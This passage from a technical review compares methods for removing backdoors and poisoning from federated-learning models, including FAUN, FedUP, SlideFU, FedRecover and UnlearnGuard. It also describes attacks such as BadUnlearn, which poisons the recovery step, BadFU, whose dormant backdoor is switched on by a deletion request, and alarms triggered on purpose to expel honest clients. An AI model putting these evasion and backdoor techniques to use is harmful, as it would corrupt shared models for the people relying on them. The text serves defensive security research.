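FAUN, the method in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, uses only each attacker's last ten updates. The server averages them to smooth out differences between rounds. It then searches for a small change to this average, of length at most 1, that makes the model's errors on a small clean dataset as large as possible. This is meant to turn a sample of the attacker's behaviour into its most harmful version. The server averages the results over all the attackers and subtracts them while the honest clients train:

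new model = current model + honest update − (average malicious update + worst-case change)

It repeats this for ten rounds, with a new worst-case change each time. The honest clients then continue alone, for 50 rounds in total.

The published formulas do not fully match this explanation. In them, the server chooses the worst-case change by testing the model with that change subtracted, and then subtracts it. As written, this moves the model towards high error on clean data instead of away from it. The notation may contain a mistake. If it doesn't, FAUN may work partly by damaging the model, including its backdoor, and leaving the honest clients to retrain the model on the normal task.

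FAUN also does not calculate how much poison there is to remove. It takes the direction of the correction from the stored updates, and the number of elimination rounds sets the amount. In the main experiment, 6 of 20 clients were malicious. If all clients carry equal weight, ten rounds of attack add three times the attackers' average update to the model. FAUN subtracts that average ten times, which is as much as about 33 rounds of attack would add.

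The results were nevertheless close to retraining on two image datasets and on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories.

| Dataset | Attack success before | After FAUN | After retraining | Accuracy after FAUN | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| AG News | 44.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 90.2% | 90.3% |

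FAUN needed a quarter as many rounds as retraining. On MNIST it finished in 124 seconds, less than a third of the time retraining took. Two elimination rounds brought attack success below 10%, and eight brought it below 1%. FAUN also repaired damage from Trim, an untargeted attack, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 31.3% to 82.2%, compared with 84.5% after retraining.

### FedUP: pruning from a single round

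FedUP needs even less history. The server takes the models that clients sent in the last round, averages the honest and malicious ones separately, and gives each parameter a score:

score = (malicious average − honest average)² × global parameter

A parameter of 0.5 on which the two groups differ by 0.3 scores 0.045. A parameter of 2 on which they differ by 0.2 scores 0.08, so the server prunes it first. The formula gives negative parameters negative scores, which would protect them from pruning. But *FedUP* describes the method as removing parameters of large magnitude, so the score is presumably meant to ignore the parameter's sign.

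The server averages the honest models, which leaves out the attackers' latest updates, and then sets the highest-scoring parameters in each convolutional and fully connected layer to zero. The honest clients then train for a few rounds. In the backdoor tests, the server pruned 10–12% of parameters when clients had similar data and 3–5% when they did not. Honest clients with different data also disagree with one another, so heavy pruning would destroy more of what they had learned.

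The attackers in these tests added a white square to 10% of their CIFAR-10 images. The table shows results with 20 clients. Attack success is the model's accuracy on the attackers' falsified data.

| Malicious clients | Clients' data | Attack success before | After FedUP | After retraining | Recovery rounds | Retraining rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Similar | 83% | 4% | 3% | 3 | 46 |
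| 9 | Similar | 93% | 3% | 2% | 3 | 37 |
| 6 | Different | 73% | 3% | 2% | 2 | 56 |
| 9 | Different | 90% | 3% | 2% | 2 | 47 |

Accuracy on normal inputs fell by at most two points.

The choice of which parameters to prune mattered. When the server expelled the attackers but pruned nothing, part of the backdoor remained after ten rounds of honest training. Pruning the same share of parameters at random helped only a little. Choosing them based only on the malicious clients' parameters removed the backdoor, but accuracy usually took eight to ten rounds to recover. The main benefit of also comparing with honest clients was therefore to avoid pruning useful parameters.

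*FedUP* also compares its method with NoT, which reverses the signs of the parameters in the network's first layer. NoT uses no information about the attackers, yet it also removed the backdoor, although recovery took 5 to 20 rounds instead of one to three. Some backdoors do not survive a large disruption followed by honest training, so a low attack success rate after a repair is weak evidence that the server correctly located the poison.

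### Whether recent updates reveal the whole damage

FAUN assumes that malicious clients keep pushing the model in the same harmful direction, so that their recent updates represent their whole influence. Similarly, FedUP's proof that it can handle any malicious minority assumes that the backdoor lies in the parameters on which malicious and benign clients disagreed most in the last round.

Subtracting recent poisoned updates from the model is most likely to work when an attacker uses one trigger and one target label throughout and is still attacking when the server detects it. Even then, recent updates can misrepresent the accumulated damage. Suppose each poisoned update moves the model by 1 unit in a direction that honest training corrects by 10% per round, and by 0.1 units in a direction that it never corrects. After 200 poisoned rounds, the displacement is 10 units in the first direction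 and 20 in the second. But each recent poisoned update still moves the model ten times as far in the first direction as in the second. If the server subtracts enough of their average to cancel the first displacement, which honest training would have corrected anyway, it removes only 1 of the 20 units in the second.

An attacker who stops poisoning before being detected is harder to deal with. After ten honest rounds, FAUN's window contains no poisoned updates, so the server subtracts the client's honest updates instead. FedUP has the same problem after one honest round. The experiments in *FedUP* don't cover this case, because the server always removes attackers while they are still attacking.

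The nearest evidence is a test in which the server wrongly expelled an honest client and pruned the model accordingly. With 20 clients and similar data, accuracy on that client's data fell from 98% to 83%, still well above the 74% on test data, so the model had kept much of what it learned from the client. If an attacker had returned to honest training, its last model would probably look as ordinary as the honest client's, and the server would have little to help it find the backdoor.

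Intermittent attacks cause a milder version of this problem. If a client poisons every tenth round, FAUN's average contains one poisoned update and nine honest ones. FedUP could do better if the poisoned update itself triggers the alarm, because the server would then compare models from the right round.

If an attacker plants one backdoor and later switches to another, a short window may contain only the second, while a running total includes both. Liu and Papadimitratos tested a change of target by having attackers relabel water-covered roads as wet for ten rounds and as dry for the next 50. The final model recognised 79% of water-covered roads and mistook only 3% for dry ones. But the effect of label flipping usually fades soon after the attack stops, so an abandoned backdoor would be a harder test.

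The server also has to find enough of the attackers. Wu and colleagues had four clients each plant a different part of a trigger in an MNIST model. Removing one client's updates disabled its part, but the complete trigger still worked, so the server had to remove the updates of at least two of the four.

*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) does not use the attackers' updates. During training, each client looks for suspicious examples in its own data and trains a small generator to produce similar ones. The server combines the generators, creates images that resemble triggered inputs, and trains the finished model to give no preferred answer on them. This reduced attack success to as little as 3.9%, with accuracy above 91%. However, the method assumes that malicious clients build their generators as instructed, and one that sent a useless generator would withhold information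 the server needs.

### An attacker who prepares for the repair

In most of these tests, the attackers did not adapt to the repair method. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes an attacker who knows the server's defence, its settings and every honest update before sending its own. In a test of this attacker on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, the server tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the global model on 2,000 clean images, fewer than an average client held. With just one malicious client, the backdoor still worked on 87% of triggered inputs after fine-tuning.

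Fenaux and colleagues explain that fine-tuning removes weakly embedded backdoors, but changing the model enough to remove a strong one also destroys its normal accuracy. Filters that reject unusual updates, by contrast, catch large deviations but miss small ones. They therefore combine the two, so that the filter limits how strongly an attacker can embed a backdoor and fine-tuning removes what gets through.

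The table shows results against the same kind of attacker. In the first three rows, the attacker controlled eight of the 20 clients, the largest number tested.

| Filter or combining rule used with fine-tuning | Malicious clients | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 8 | 14% | 75% |
| Krum | 8 | 27% | 76% |
| Multi-Metrics, which scores updates by several distances | 8 | 36% | 80% |
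| Norm clipping | 4 | 68% | 84% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 85% | 79% |

Fenaux and colleagues describe the first three combinations as undefeated, apparently because attack success stayed below 50%. A backdoor that works on a third of triggered inputs could still be useful to an attacker. Accuracy was also three to eight points lower than the 83% an undefended model reached with one attacker. The last two rows show that adding fine-tuning to a robust combining rule does not always stop the backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the right pair of defences can stop every backdoor.

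They did not test FAUN, FedUP or distillation. FAUN and FedUP change the model more selectively than fine-tuning does, so the result does not carry over directly. But these methods must also remove the backdoor without harming performance on the normal task, and an attacker could try to make the backdoor harder to separate from that task. A server also cannot add the combined defence after a late alarm, because the filter has to limit the poisoned updates during training.

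## Storage, privacy and new risks of the recovery step

A longer window gives the server more old models to return to after a late alarm. It also takes more storage, which is a far bigger concern for the clients' updates than for the global models.

### What the server has to keep

Suppose a model has 10 million parameters of four bytes each, and the same 100 clients take part in each of 1,000 rounds. One update takes up 40 megabytes, a round of updates 4 gigabytes and the whole run 4 terabytes. A three-round window takes up 12 gigabytes.

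Jiang and colleagues give formulas for the storage and client work of the methods they compare. The table applies these formulas to the example and adds rows for two windows and an archive of global models. The FedRecover row leaves out abnormality fixing, which adds some client work.

| Method | Updates kept | Global models kept | New training rounds per remaining client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | None | 40 MB | 1,000 |
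| FedRecover | 4 TB | 40 GB | 122 |
| FedEraser, every second round | 2 TB | 40 MB | 500, each shorter than usual |
| Crab, 60% of rounds and 70% of clients | 1.7 TB | 24 GB | Up to 600 |
| SlideFU, 3 rounds | 12 GB | 120 MB | 1 |
| SlideFU, 21 rounds | 84 GB | 840 MB | 1 |
| Archive of global models | None | 40 GB | One for every round undone |

Jiang and colleagues also count the storage of every update as a requirement of retraining, although retraining uses none of the stored updates. Their figure for Crab leaves out temporary storage. The server has to hold all the updates from a period until the model's error score has fallen by 10%, and only then selects which ones to keep. Late in training, such a fall can take a long time, and a period of 200 rounds would need 800 gigabytes.

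Cao and colleagues consider full storage reasonable because the server is often a data centre, which is plausible for small models. Wang and colleagues, who designed the BadUnlearn attack, needed up to 200 gigabytes to store the updates from 100 clients over 2,000 rounds, or about 1 megabyte per update. For a model with a billion parameters, however, the updates in the example would take up 400 terabytes, and a three-round window would take up 1.2 terabytes.

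### Old models and old lengths are cheap

All 1,000 global models together take up a hundredth of the space that the updates do. The mixed schedule, which keeps at most 23 checkpoints after 2,000 rounds, would take up less than 1 gigabyte.

Saving storage is therefore a poor reason to delete the last clean model. The main drawback of rolling back to an old checkpoint is the extra training clients must then do.

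Calibration doesn't require whole stored updates either, because it uses only their lengths. A server could calculate each update's length on arrival and then delete the update. Lengths for 100 clients and 1,000 rounds would fill 400 kilobytes. SlideFU's detector would still need the last-layer parameters from the two latest rounds. FedRecover could not save space this way, because it adds a correction to every entry of the stored update.

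If the server stores only lengths, the main limit on SlideFU's window is the error from replaying one fixed direction. This error grows with every rebuilt round.

### Why secure aggregation gets in the way

Individual updates can reveal something about a client's data, and secure aggregation hides them by adding random masks that cancel in the sum. *Guaranteeing Data Privacy in Federated Unlearning with Dynamic User Participation* (2024) describes a version in which each pair of clients shares a random mask, which one client adds and the other subtracts.

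In round 1 of the three-client example, the weighted honest updates of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.15 and 0.3. Suppose A and B share the mask 7, A and C share −4, and B and C share 2. A then sends 3.5, B sends −4.85 and C sends 2.3. The server learns little from any one of these numbers, but they add up to 0.95, the correct average. If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so the clients split the secrets behind their masks into shares beforehand, and any sufficiently large group can reconstruct a missing secret.

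If C attacks with +20, the total becomes 4.65. The server can detect that the model has jumped but not which client caused it. SlideFU's trust factor cannot work here because it needs each client's update. FedEraser, FedRecover and Crab also store each client's updates separately. Switching off the masks after an alarm would not reveal the earlier updates, and Ng and colleagues argue that secure aggregation must also stay active during recovery.

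Calibration is easier to combine with secure aggregation than detection is. In SlideFU, each client's rebuilt updates all point in the same direction, so clients could store the lengths of their own updates, scale up their new updates to match the total length, and send them masked. The server could then rebuild the model from one sum. Cai and colleagues do not propose this, and it would prevent the server from checking the lengths, so an undetected attacker could exaggerate its own.

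### Designs that work with hidden updates

BaFFLe judges only the global model, so the server can detect a bad round and undo it but cannot tell which clients to expel. Keeping a long archive of models would let the server roll back further, but the attacker would still take part in later training.

The departing client can also help remove its own influence. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Badfu*, describe FedU, in which the client estimates the effect of the data it wants removed and subtracts it from its update. In *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025), the departing client trains as usual, and then the client or the server reverses the sign of its update. The size of the reversed update needs careful control, because a large one can push the model too far. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) uses homomorphic encryption,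 which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Departing clients send an encrypted record of their past contributions, and the server subtracts it without seeing its contents.

These methods all depend on the departing client's honesty. In the three-client example, C's attack raises the parameter by 4. If C reports a contribution of −4 instead of 4, subtracting it raises the parameter by another 4.

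A compromise is to apply secure aggregation within smaller groups, so that the server sees one sum per group. *SAFELearning* (2021) assigns clients to groups at random and discloses some parameters, which lets the server look for backdoors. In tests with 1,000 simulated users, this made training more robust against an adaptive backdoor attack, and the protocol needed less computation than ordinary secure aggregation.

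But grouping clients makes it harder to expel only the malicious ones. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server divides all 100 into random groups of ten, an average of 6.7 groups will contain an attacker. Discarding those groups would remove all ten attackers but also about 57 of the 90 honest clients. Smaller groups would reduce this loss but hide each client's update less well.

Recovery can leak information even when secure aggregation works as intended. Lu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that compare a model before and after a record is deleted to infer whether the record was in the training data, or to reconstruct it. Clients normally receive the model before and after a rollback, so they could attempt the same comparison. But a rollback also changes several rounds of other clients' training, which may make one client's data harder to isolate.

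### What a false alarm costs

A long rollback needs a much more reliable alarm than a short one, because each false alarm discards more work. BaFFLe undoes only one round per alarm, so it can tolerate the false-alarm rate of just under 5% that Andreina and colleagues give as an upper limit. If every alarm undid 21 rounds and the clients had to repeat them, a 5% rate would stop training, because the next alarm would arrive after about 20 rounds on average. At 1%, about a fifth of the work would be lost.

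SlideFU loses less time because it rebuilds the undone rounds after one round of new training. But it expels a fixed share of the clients each time it rolls back. If that share is 20% and the server never readmits anyone, three false alarms reduce 50 honest clients to 26.

The trust factor is higher for clients whose updates agree with the global model, so the expelled clients are not a random sample. In the three-client example, honest training settles at 2.90, where A sends +0.05, B sends −0.45 and C sends +0.55. All three updates keep their direction from round to round, but only B's has the opposite sign to the model, so B's trust factor is 0 and the other two are 1. After a false alarm, SlideFU would expel B, and the model would move to 3.29, further from the value of 2 that suits B's data.

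In a real system, B might be a hospital that specialises in one disease. Ng and colleagues warn that removing a client with rare data can harm the model disproportionately. Ordinary accuracy may not show this harm if the test set contains few of the affected cases.

Cao and colleagues report that FedRecover remains about as accurate as retraining even when the detector wrongly flags some honest clients. The retrained model also excludes those clients, so the comparison does not show how much excluding them reduces accuracy.

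### Alarms that an attacker wants

An attacker could also trigger alarms deliberately. A client that sends random noise can lower the model's accuracy enough to start a SlideFU recovery, and the server then has to expel its fixed share of clients. Other malicious clients whose updates keep a steady direction may score better than honest clients that are correcting the damage, as C did in the earlier example with two poisoned rounds.

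Suppose ten of 50 clients are malicious and each alarm expels 20% of the remaining clients, all of them honest. The attackers' share rises from 20% to 38% after three alarms and to more than half after five. This is a worst case, because the client that sends noise would probably rank near the bottom and be expelled. An attacker with many clients might still accept that loss.

Cai and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to trigger a rollback, so it is unclear how well such an attack would work. Expelling only clients whose trust scores fall below a set threshold would avoid removing a fixed number of clients after every alarm. However, an attacker could still waste training rounds, and an honest client with unusual data could still fall below the threshold.

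### Poisoning the recovery

During recovery, the server relies on the clients it has not expelled. BadUnlearn exploits this with malicious clients that behave honestly during the original training, which helps them avoid detection. They attack only during recovery, when the server asks for new updates, by sending updates that move the rebuilt model back towards the poisoned one.

Wang and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 100 clients. The server expelled 20 attackers, and 16 of the remaining 80 clients then attacked the recovery. The table shows error rates on normal inputs when the original attack was Trim, the untargeted attack from the FedRecover experiments.

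| Combining rule | Poisoned model | FedRecover without interference | FedRecover under BadUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 23% | 5% | 24% |
| Median | 41% | 11% | 39% |
| Trimmed mean | 20% | 15% | 23% |

Under BadUnlearn, recovery left the model about as inaccurate as before. The attack was nearly as effective when the malicious clients did not know which combining rule the server used. It also worked against FATS, which had an error rate of 25%. BadUnlearn did little harm to FedRecover when nobody had attacked the original training, because it then pulled the model towards a clean one.

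The evidence for backdoors is narrower. BadUnlearn preserved a backdoor almost completely under federated averaging. Under the median and the trimmed mean, the original backdoor worked on only 1% of triggered inputs, so there was almost nothing to preserve.

The tests did not include SlideFU. An undetected attacker can take part in one round of its recovery, compared with 222 in a 2,000-round run of FedRecover, but that one round has more influence on the result. Only an experiment could show which difference matters more.

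### UnlearnGuard

Wang and colleagues propose UnlearnGuard as a defence. Like FedRecover, it estimates what the clients would have sent, but it checks each estimate against that client's stored updates from the current round and the previous five. The distance version accepts an estimate if it is no further from any stored update than the stored updates are from one another. Otherwise the server requests a real update from the client. The direction version compares angles, then scales the estimate to a typical length of past updates.

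When BadUnlearn followed a Trim attack, the distance version had error rates of 7% to 14%, and the direction version had error rates of 6% to 9%. When the original attack was a backdoor, both versions reduced its success rate to at most 1%. Even when the attacker knew the filter, error rates stayed at or below 16% for the distance version and 8% for the direction version.

Why the filter works is less clear. An honest client's stored updates may have been correcting for the original attack, in which case a good estimate should differ from them. Suppose C in the three-client example sends +20 every round. A's stored updates for rounds 3 to 8 range from −2.72 to −4.65, so they are at most 1.93 apart. From the clean rebuilt model, A would send about +0.19 in round 8. An exact estimate is therefore 4.84 away from the latest stored update and fails the test. The server then asks A to train again,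 which is safe but adds work. If the server rejected a hidden attacker's estimate in the same way, the attacker would get another chance to send a poisoned update.

The printed condition for the direction version sets an upper limit on how closely the estimate may match the stored updates, so an estimate pointing the opposite way would pass. If the server is allowed to compare a stored update with itself, the limit is 1 and every estimate passes. The condition may contain a mistake. If the experiments used it as printed, clients would have sent real updates only in the first five rounds, which would explain some of the protection against BadUnlearn.

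Wang and colleagues also prove that UnlearnGuard's model stays close to a retrained one. The theorem assumes strongly convex error functions and a server that detected every malicious client during the original training. BadUnlearn depends on clients the server missed, so the theorem does not cover the attack that UnlearnGuard is meant to stop.

UnlearnGuard starts from θ_0 and needs the full history of updates. A three-round window would be too short even for its filter. UnlearnGuard would need substantial changes to protect SlideFU, and no experiment has tested such a version.

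### BadFU and deletion requests

In *Badfu*, Lu and colleagues propose an attack that uses a deletion request to activate a dormant backdoor. A malicious client trains on two sets of images containing the trigger, one with the attacker's chosen label and the other with the correct labels as camouflage. The camouflage images suppress the backdoor during training. The client then asks the server to delete the camouflage images' influence, as privacy law may entitle it to do, and the backdoor becomes active.

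Lu and colleagues simulated five clients, one of them malicious. The backdoor images made up less than 2% of all the training data. The table shows attack success before and after deletion.

| Deletion method | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | CIFAR-10 | 21.6% | 99.3% |
| FedEraser | CIFAR-10 | 21.6% | 90.8% |
| SIFU | CIFAR-10 | 14.7% | 85.6% |
| FedU | MNIST | 24.1% | 60.1% |

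Accuracy on normal inputs changed by less than two points in all four cases. Retraining activated the backdoor most strongly because it removed the camouflage completely but kept the backdoor images. Being close to a retrained model is therefore no protection when the attacker chooses what the server removes. Combining updates with the median kept attack success on CIFAR-10 below 7% before the deletion, but the rate rose to 96% afterwards.

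The backdoor was not perfectly hidden. On CIFAR-100, it already worked on about 39% of triggered inputs when the client used equal numbers of backdoor and camouflage images. Doubling the number of camouflage images reduced this to 24–27%. A deletion request from an honest client did not activate the backdoor.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the server compare the data in a deletion request with ordinary training data and reject suspicious requests. This would be difficult in federated learning because the server normally sees neither set of data.

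*FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes another attack through deletion requests, this one without a backdoor. The malicious client alters the data it asks the server to forget so that the model misclassifies a particular person, for example by giving them a low credit rating. The attack succeeded 80% of the time with malicious requests for only 0.3% of the data. Chen and colleagues found that these requests produced unusually large updates in the early rounds, and their defence shrinks such updates.

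Neither attack applies directly to SlideFU, which expels whole clients after an alarm and does not process requests to delete particular examples. Expelling the BadFU client would also stop it from training on more backdoor images. But an attacker with two clients could give the backdoor images to one and the camouflage to the other, then provoke an alarm that expels the camouflage client. SlideFU would remove that client's updates from the window while the backdoor client continued to train. The backdoor might then become active over the following rounds, but this version of the attack is untested.
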